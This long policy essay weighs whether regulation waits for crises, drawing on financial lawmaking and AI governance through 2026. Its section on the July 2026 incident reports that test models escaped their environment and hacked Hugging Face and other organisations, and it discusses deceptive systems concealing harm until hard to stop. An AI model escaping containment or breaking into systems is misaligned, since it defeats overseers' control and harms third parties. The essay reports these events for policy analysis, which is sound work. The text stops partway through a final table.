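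*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* gives her general argument. Congress passes major financial laws in crises, when it knows little about what went wrong, so it adopts "off-the-rack solutions often poorly fashioned to the problem at hand". Markets keep changing, so the rules are bound to have flaws, and those flaws last because American institutions make any law hard to repeal.

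Plans written before a crisis are not necessarily better, because each answers the problem its author had in mind, which may not be the one that causes the next crash. Roosevelt's industrial codes drew on the government's management of industry in the First World War, and they suited a depression badly. Warren's plan did address the right problem, because she had identified the abusive mortgages before they brought down the banks. Preparation therefore helps when the author has diagnosed the right problem, which is hard to know beforehand.

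Delay also causes problems. Romano's essay *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that regulators had missed 45 per cent of the act's 280 rule-making deadlines after four years. Others blamed lobbying by banks, but Romano blames the way Congress made the law. Her account is plausible because Congress left many of the hardest decisions to the agencies, though both explanations could be true.

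Romano proposes two remedies. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), one is to give crisis laws and the regulations under them an expiry date (a sunset clause), with a compulsory review beforehand. The other is to let regulators grant waivers so that firms can test alternatives on a small scale.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, whose "Regulatory Sine Curve" describes how reforms weaken as memories fade, thinks Romano worries about the wrong danger. In his view, only a catastrophe lets legislators overcome the financial industry, so the alternative to a hasty law is usually no law. He calls preventing system-wide risk "a political orphan", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance summary, because few groups lobby for it in normal times. An expiry date would give the industry another chance to defeat the law after the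 public had stopped paying attention.

The two disagree about whether bad laws passed in a crisis last too long or good ones weaken too quickly. Since 2008 the written capital rules have mostly lasted while supervision has weakened, so each is partly right. Their dispute over sunset clauses is easier to test, because Congress has often used such clauses.

- **Consumer credit controls.** The government limited instalment lending in 1941 to hold down demand during the war. Congress set an end date in 1947, then renewed or revived the controls four times, Levitin's account shows, before they ended in 1952.
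- **Terrorism insurance.** After the attacks of 2001, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers and property owners wanted this to continue, and Congress had renewed it four times by 2019.
- **The expanded child tax credit.** It lapsed after one year because its beneficiaries had no strong lobby.

Expiry dates seem to favour laws with organised supporters, whether or not the laws are good. Limits on bank risk have few such supporters, so they are among the laws most likely to lapse. This supports Coffee's argument about bank regulation in particular.

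Deposit insurance is Romano's best evidence, whether or not she approves of the result. The permanent scheme in the 1933 law would have covered deposits of any size, in full up to $10,000 and in part above that, but it never took effect. Congress extended the temporary fund twice, and in August 1935 it replaced the original plan with one that covered only the first $5,000. The temporary fund's deadlines forced Congress to reconsider the plan while the issue was still current, and the small banks that benefited from insurance were there to defend it.

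Requiring a review without setting an expiry date reduces the risk that a rule will lapse before it is replaced. Dodd-Frank requires the consumer bureau to assess each major rule within five years. The bureau's 2019 assessment of the mortgage rules helped lead to a new test for which loans count as safe, with no gap in the rules for lenders. But a review changes a rule only if the agency's leaders want to act on it.

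### Deciding the response in advance

Legislators can avoid some of this dispute by passing a crisis law in advance. The response then needs no new vote, and nobody has to draft the law hurriedly during the crisis.

Standby powers let officials act when they judge that there is an emergency. When Roosevelt closed every bank in March 1933, he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law from the First World War. It was a doubtful basis for closing banks in peacetime, so he asked Congress to confirm the order, which it did within hours. In 1932 Congress had also allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to businesses other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve made little use of this power in the 1930s and then none for decades, until it helped rescue Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG in 2008. Congress later barred it from using the power to save a single failing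 company.

Living wills also settle the response beforehand, but officials may decline to follow them, as the Swiss authorities did with Credit Suisse in 2023.

Automatic measures take effect without a new decision. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out more as soon as more people lose their jobs. Other measures need a trigger, a rule that activates them when an indicator passes a set level. Policymakers must choose an indicator that moves early enough and is hard to manipulate, and they must decide what ends the response.

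The effect of a plan made before a crisis can depend heavily on the conditions written into it. The American programme of extended unemployment benefits, which dates from 1970, adds weeks of payments in a state when at least 5 per cent of insured workers are drawing regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. That rate must also be at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years.

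Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 3 per cent in one year, 4 per cent in the next and 5.5 per cent in the third. The third-year rate is 157 per cent of the average for the previous two years (3.5 per cent), so the extra benefits begin. In the fourth year the rate is still 5.5 per cent, but that is only 116 per cent of the new two-year average (4.75 per cent), so the benefits stop even though unemployment has not fallen.

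The second condition limits the programme to worsening slumps, so benefits can end during a long one while unemployment is still high. The unemployment measure has a similar flaw, because people who have used up their regular benefits are no longer counted, even if they are still out of work. States may choose an alternative trigger based on total unemployment, and in December 2010 Congress let them look back three years instead of two, but the longer period only postponed the problem. California's extended benefits ended in May 2012, when nearly 11 per cent of its workforce was unemployed, because the rate was no longer far enough above its earlier level.

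A trigger can also respond too late. Credit Suisse had issued bonds that would take losses if the bank's capital fell below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, 7 per cent for some of them. In March 2023 its reported capital was still about 14 per cent, but customers were leaving so fast that the bank could not survive. The regulator instead wiped out about 16 billion Swiss francs of the bonds under a separate clause about government support. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked the legal authority to do so, and the regulator appealed.

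An automatic trigger can also raise a false alarm. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. The rule would have triggered payments in every American recession since 1970. In July 2024 the rate met that threshold, partly because more people had started looking for work, and no recession followed over the next year. Under her proposal, households would have received about $200 billion.

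## Whether AI governance should wait for a crisis

AI governance means the laws, agencies and agreements that control how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is voluntary, and people who want binding rules disagree about whether governments will adopt them before something goes badly wrong. Many expect to need a warning shot, an AI incident that does serious harm but leaves governments able to respond, and some admit they hope for one.

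### Is a disaster necessary?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid global progress may be possible only after a crisis. It says the United States has no incentive to bind its own AI companies by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than the major companies spend in a week. A crisis could end the deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation.

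They predict this but do not recommend waiting, and they call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in advance. In their view, governments should use the time before a crisis to draft agreements and strengthen their technical agencies, because this preparation largely determines how good the resulting rules will be.

The law professor Simon Chesterman puts the prediction more strongly in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), writing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. All three came out of wars, so they are weak evidence about the effects of accidents. The League also did not outlast the next war.

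Chesterman also gives an example of swift action, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Governments signed it two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, before the damage had hurt many people. An alarming discovery was enough, but the circumstances were unusually good. DuPont, the largest maker of the harmful chemicals, expected to be able to sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have none to sell.

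Other advocates deny that a catastrophe is needed. They point out that concern about AI grew quickly in early 2026 without one, and that job losses or smaller incidents could also create political will. They mainly argue that the usual historical comparisons mislead, because politicians' own lives were not at stake in most past disasters, so they could wait for a disaster before acting. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, so the advocates expect that a government that understood this would treat it like the threat of war. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first explosion.

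The nuclear record only partly supports this. Governments did act before the first explosion, but they acted to build the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to plan for international control, and neither took up the idea. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies and reports that radical proposals got a serious hearing for a few years, partly because of the bomb's spectacular impact. One was the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Fear of destruction led the great powers to negotiate, but they could not agree on what each would give up.

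### The case for holding back

A different group would delay strict rules until the harms of AI are clear. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this view and quotes its main supporters. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado first wanted to know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024.

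The best argument for waiting is that early rules can be wrong and last anyway. Chesterman mentions the American computer crime law of 1984, under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court did not clearly narrow it until 2021. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then had to add rules for a kind of AI that the draft had barely considered. Roberta Romano criticizes laws passed in a crisis for addressing the wrong problem and being hard to repeal, and that criticism applies equally to laws passed too early.

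Waiting for a crisis could also make AI harder to control. Chesterman cites David Collingridge, who pointed out that a new technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects.

Casper and colleagues add that the evidence may never arrive by itself, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. A good safety record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that uncover evidence about AI risks.

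They also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. This comparison is less convincing, because a demand can be reasonable even if some people once made it in bad faith. A better reason for caution is that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about either. The two sides disagree mainly about rules that restrict what companies may build. A mistaken reporting rule does little harm, and regulators can drop it. A mistaken restriction may send research abroad or protect the firms that have already adapted to it, as airline regulation did. The case for waiting is therefore fairly strong for restrictions but weak for reporting.

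### What Chatham House takes from three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on three earlier crises. They think the response to the 2008 crash succeeded because it met four conditions:

- **Symmetric harm.** All the major economies suffered at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
- **Clarity about the cause.** Experts understood how the panic was spreading.
- **Existing institutions.** Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there.
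- **Concentrated authority.** Emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

The second case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. A security researcher stopped it by buying an internet domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any body with jurisdiction.

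Their third case, COVID-19, is a warning. The pandemic killed more than seven million people by the official count, yet governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Health ministers adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider it weak on vaccine access and funding.

Three cases cannot establish four conditions, because the crises differed in many other ways. Some details also fit the conditions only loosely. Canada, Australia and China had no major bank failures in 2008 but joined the Basel III reforms, so equal harm may matter less than the list suggests. Britain's cyber security centre opened in 2016, and UN experts agreed on the main norms on cyberattacks in 2015, both before WannaCry. These dates do fit another of the paper's claims, that crises speed up the use of existing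 arrangements and rarely create new ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues also write that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind", and that its durability depends heavily on preparation. The first claim is true but broad, since "some kind" includes Roosevelt's short-lived industrial codes and the many financial controls that seem to fade within a few years. Famous crises are also a biased sample. Few people would think to include the American bank failures of 2023, which did not lead to stricter capital rules.

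The second claim is weaker. Preparation helped officials act quickly in 2008, but the reforms that lasted were mostly those that somebody gained from defending. Most AI safety rules would have few such defenders, because people rarely notice the accidents a rule prevents. A requirement for outside audits might last longer, since the auditors would earn fees from it and lobby to keep it.

### The 2026 trial

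A minor warning shot came in July 2026. According to news coverage republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), two models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had conducted the whole intrusion. The agent had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no sign that it had altered the public models. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, according to Fortune (2026).

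Members of Congress reacted within days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits, according to another report on Lieu's website. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office asked for hearings and pointed out that models made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had also left their tests three times to hack other organisations, which Anthropic took months to notice.

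Then the effort slowed. In August, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam told Defense One (2026) that the window for action was closing. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". By the end of the month, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

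*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

By 4 December Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI and had passed none of them, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu was still trying to pass his own bill in the last weeks of the session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

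The White House did more, though without legislation. At the end of September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the administration already in effect requires companies to get its approval before releasing an advanced model.

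Critics call the response weak mainly because no new federal statute supports it, so this president or the next could abandon it without Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus in Congress to Trump's opposition to regulation. In Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen called for mandatory incident reports and independent safety tests, and warned that the next event could do far more damage.

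Even the shutdown bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the bill generally covers only incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test.

It is also unclear how much of the response the incident caused. Trump had already asked companies in early June to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Chesterman attributes that step to worries about cybersecurity. Sources quoted by the privacy association IAPP said the Senate talks owed more to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. This supports the view that a disaster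 is unnecessary, because fears and warnings moved politicians about as far as the break-in did, though none of the three has yet produced a law.

2026 is an imperfect test for two reasons. Five months is a short time, given that the Dodd-Frank Act took nearly two years. The harm was also small, since one AI company's agent broke into another AI company and most voters lost nothing. Congress might have responded differently to an attack on a hospital or an airport. That is plausible, but it is open to Rodrik's objection to the crisis hypothesis, that any failure to reform can be explained afterward by saying the crisis was too small. People who expect a larger incident to bring binding rules should say in advance how large it would have to be.

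### How far the analogy with economic crises holds

Countries survive economic crises, and the United States in 1933 and Iceland in 2008 still had courts, legislatures and officials who could write new rules. The first serious AI disaster might leave less intact. A deceptive system could also avoid doing visible harm until it was very hard to stop, in which case there would be no early warning. The July break-in was easily survivable, but that is little evidence that accidents with much more capable models would be.

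The cause was fairly clear in July because OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. It could easily have been unclear, since the victim described the attack publicly before OpenAI did, and Anthropic missed its own incidents for months. If a model contributed to a market crash or a power cut, investigators would have to separate its role from everyone else's, using records that mostly belong to the company under suspicion.

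Central banks had a century or more of experience by 2008, and no AI institution has anything comparable. Several governments run AI safety institutes, and Wilkinson and colleagues would like to give them formal duties in a crisis. But the institutes are small and depend on companies for access to models. The National Recovery Administration was similarly dependent, because it had to borrow its experts from the industries it regulated. Governments are better placed to deal with hacking, because many countries already have capable cyber security agencies.

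AI also changes faster than banking. Regulators were late with many of the Dodd-Frank rules, but banks were still recognisably the same kind of business when the rules arrived. AI companies release new models several times a year. The strongest bill now in draft would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A rule written for one generation of models may lose its effect through drift before anybody enforces it.

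The crash of 2008 hurt most large economies together, but an AI accident could hurt one country and look like an opportunity to its rival. A shock can also speed up a race, as when the United States spent more on science and rockets after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Hatz describes an argument that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Loss of control over a powerful AI would endanger both China and the United States, so it could lead them to cooperate, but only if both believed in the danger.

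### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are invented. Each strategy aims at binding rules that last.

| Strategy | First serious incident is survivable | Governments then adopt binding rules | The rules last | Chance of lasting reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without a plan | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Wait with a plan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

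The first factor is the same in both rows because a draft law does not make an accident milder. The plan raises the second factor because officials have something to adopt while the public is still paying attention. It raises the third on the assumption that a carefully written law lasts longer than a hasty one, which the financial record does little to support. If the third factor stays at 0.5, the chance with a plan is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.15, which is still better than the 0.10 without one.

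The third strategy is to try to legislate now and keep the plan as a fallback. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the law passes, and a 0.5 chance that it lasts if it does. In the other 0.8 of cases the attempt fails and the country is back to waiting with a plan:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.244

This strategy is the best of the three, even though the attempt to legislate fails four times out of five. It also has an advantage not counted in the total, because an early law might prevent the first serious incident, whereas the other strategies bring rules only afterwards.

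Whether legislating early is better than waiting with a plan depends on how the early attempt affects later chances. Passing a law now gives up a later 0.18 chance of success, so legislating early is better only if the law, once passed, has more than a 0.18 chance of lasting and working. A weak law might not. Suppose legislators settle for rules mild enough to have a 0.6 chance of passing, the rules satisfy the public, and there is only a 0.1 chance that anybody later strengthens them enough to work. The total chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.132, which is lower than the chance from waiting with a plan.

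A failed attempt could also do damage, for example by making the issue partisan. If the damage cut the value of the fallback from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as having no plan, trying now would be worth 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18. That equals the value of waiting with a plan, so any greater damage would make waiting better.

Mild reforms can block stronger ones or lead to them, and the New Deal has examples of both. Deposit insurance removed much of the pressure for the Chicago Plan, whereas Social Security began small and grew. Which effect mild AI rules would have probably depends on whether they create a group with a reason to ask for more.

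## What can be enacted or prepared for AI before a crisis

Legislators have already passed several AI laws without waiting for a disaster. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act and Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring. California passed a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models in September 2025, and New York passed one that December. None of these laws will be ten years old before 2034, so the evidence covers only about their first two years. In that time, legislators in the EU, Colorado and New York all changed their laws before the main rules took effect.

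### The half of the AI Act that slipped

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loans, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The act came into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices.

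On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for AI in uses such as hiring and credit, and for AI inside regulated products, Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament and the member governments agreed, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before the first of these rules were due to begin. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit will now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028.

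The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which was true. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point to the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. But the late governments also had a vote on the delay, so a country that dislikes a rule can help postpone it by not preparing for it.

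The amendment also reduced some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support this. Machinery is now regulated largely under machinery law instead of the act. But the amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the liberal and far-right groups wanted more simplification, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Further cuts before December 2027 are quite possible.

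The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

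The difference probably has to do with who bears the burden. The high-risk rules affect many European firms and depend on 27 sets of national officials, whereas the model rules fall on a few companies, mostly American, and have one enforcer. That enforcer is small, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties also rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU cannot yet verify.

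### Two mild state laws

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no standard for the plans and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with such risks (California State Assembly analysis). Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and the law protects employees who disclose dangers (California Governor's Office, 2025).

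New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with one closer to California's law. Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

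Unlike California's act, the rewritten act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and large developers must pay assessments to cover its costs, according to BillTrack50. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans.

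### Washington against the states

The federal government could still block either state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that November. On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

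A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

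Colorado changed its law before any court had answered that question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. According to the privacy group, it drops many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure.

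Congress may decide how far states can regulate AI developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative congressman Chip Roy calling such a ban a "non-starter", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

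Those are almost exactly the areas that the California and New York laws cover. In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which stricter state laws would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. A floor would make the rules much more durable, because opponents would have to defeat them in Congress and in each state, whereas under a ceiling one weak federal law could end them everywhere. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the chances of a floor, although Trump can still veto it.

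### Drafts for an emergency

Other plans are meant for use only after something goes wrong. Chatham House, which expects rapid global progress to need a crisis, wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in cooling. A full American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to sign. No disaster preceded the signing, so the example is better evidence for drafting early than for waiting for a crisis.

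Such an agreement would come in modules, so that governments could pick the ones that fit the crisis. Suppose several countries have drafted a module on biological weapons. It specifies what AI companies must report, to whom, and which existing body will check. The countries have agreed on a red line, for instance that no model may give a novice working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. If a model crosses the line, the reporting procedure starts at once, and governments can adopt the rest of the module, which is already written.

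When a defined trigger is met, national officials could demand data from a company and temporarily restrict its model, subject to court review. AI safety institutes, which now mostly do research and testing, would become formal technical advisers and could send joint teams across borders. Developers would build in shutdown switches and "circuit breakers" that block certain outputs.

Chatham House leaves the hardest parts open. It says that triggers should be set in advance but proposes no level of harm or capability for them. Its drafts would also leave decisions on enforcement and cost sharing until governments approve them. In the war of attrition model, the dispute over who pays delays reform, so preparing a treaty without that clause may save only the weeks needed to draft the rest.

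In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building the capacity to regulate AI before deciding what to regulate. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, secure channels between allied governments and better protection against model theft. They think these measures would cost companies almost nothing and that taxpayers would bear the expense. They want to start early because an agency takes years to become competent, and AI may not allow that much time. The farm programme of the 1930s supports their argument, since it recovered from a bad start largely because the Department of Agriculture already had the experts.

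A tax-funded agency with an annual budget and no outside constituency is easy to cut, though, particularly while nothing has gone wrong. gabsherm's blog post *The Pre-Positioning Problem* lists American bodies that have already shrunk or stopped work, including the AI Safety Institute, whose mission was narrowed, and a board on major hacks that was dissolved during an investigation.

That essay is mainly about what campaigners should do. Its best example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a breach of federal agencies through a software supplier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on those recommendations, but the responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. The essay advises campaigners to get to know congressional staff, keep proposals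 short and explain the problem before a crisis happens. Some AI safety advocates go further and want every organisation in the field to keep a checklist of tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to revise it twice a year.

A checklist takes little effort to prepare and is probably worth having. But the industry is preparing too. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, and they will be meeting with the same officials when a crisis comes.

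### The autumn 2026 proposals

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

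David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The suspicion has some basis, because established airlines benefited greatly from the 1938 rules. Amodei's plan would bind his own company too, but such rules can still hurt smaller rivals more.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The proposed measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, the limits could fail as Credit Suisse's bonds did in 2023, when the indicator they relied on had barely moved while the bank was collapsing. An agreement among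 companies also carries a legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine *Reason* argued that the bill's definitions would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

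Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The EU is also trying again for a global pact, although it has so far failed to persuade Trump, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. If it resembles the Financial Stability Board, it will be able to coordinate governments but not compel them.

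### Job losses or an investment bust

AI could also cause an ordinary economic crisis. If it works very well, it may replace workers faster than they can find new jobs. If it disappoints investors, spending on data centres and chips may collapse. Investors can lose confidence quickly. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the November 2026 elections.

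Most published plans concern jobs. In October 2025 Anthropic listed policies by how severe the job losses might be, from training grants for nearly every scenario to national funds with stakes in AI companies for the worst. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, includes a public wealth fund and benefits that expand automatically when measures of job loss pass a set level. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report how many jobs they cut because of AI.

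That information would be useful, but a trigger should not depend on it, since companies can choose what to blame for a layoff. A trigger based on ordinary unemployment figures would not require anyone to establish the cause, and it would also work in an investment bust.

The existing American trigger for extended benefits works badly when jobs disappear slowly, because it requires the unemployment rate among insured workers to be at least 120 per cent of its average over the previous two years. Suppose AI raises that rate by one point a year, from 4 per cent to 10. A state that uses only this trigger would pay the benefits at 6 per cent, which is 133 per cent of the earlier average, but stop at 10 per cent, which is only 118 per cent, even though unemployment was still rising. A trigger based on the level alone would avoid this, but it still would not help graduates whom nobody hires, because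 unemployment insurance generally requires previous earnings.

A wealth fund would have to become enormous before it could replace lost wages. A fund of $1 trillion that paid out 4 per cent a year would give each of about 270 million American adults roughly $150 a year. If it held mainly AI shares, it would also pay most when AI companies prospered and least after a bust, so it would insure people against losing wages to AI but not against an AI bust.

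### Which designs could last

Earlier reforms tended to last when they had organised beneficiaries, their own income and firms that had invested in them, and when opponents found them difficult to repeal. Three of the designs have quite different prospects by these criteria.

| Design | Organised beneficiaries | Independent funding | Investment by firms | Difficulty of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
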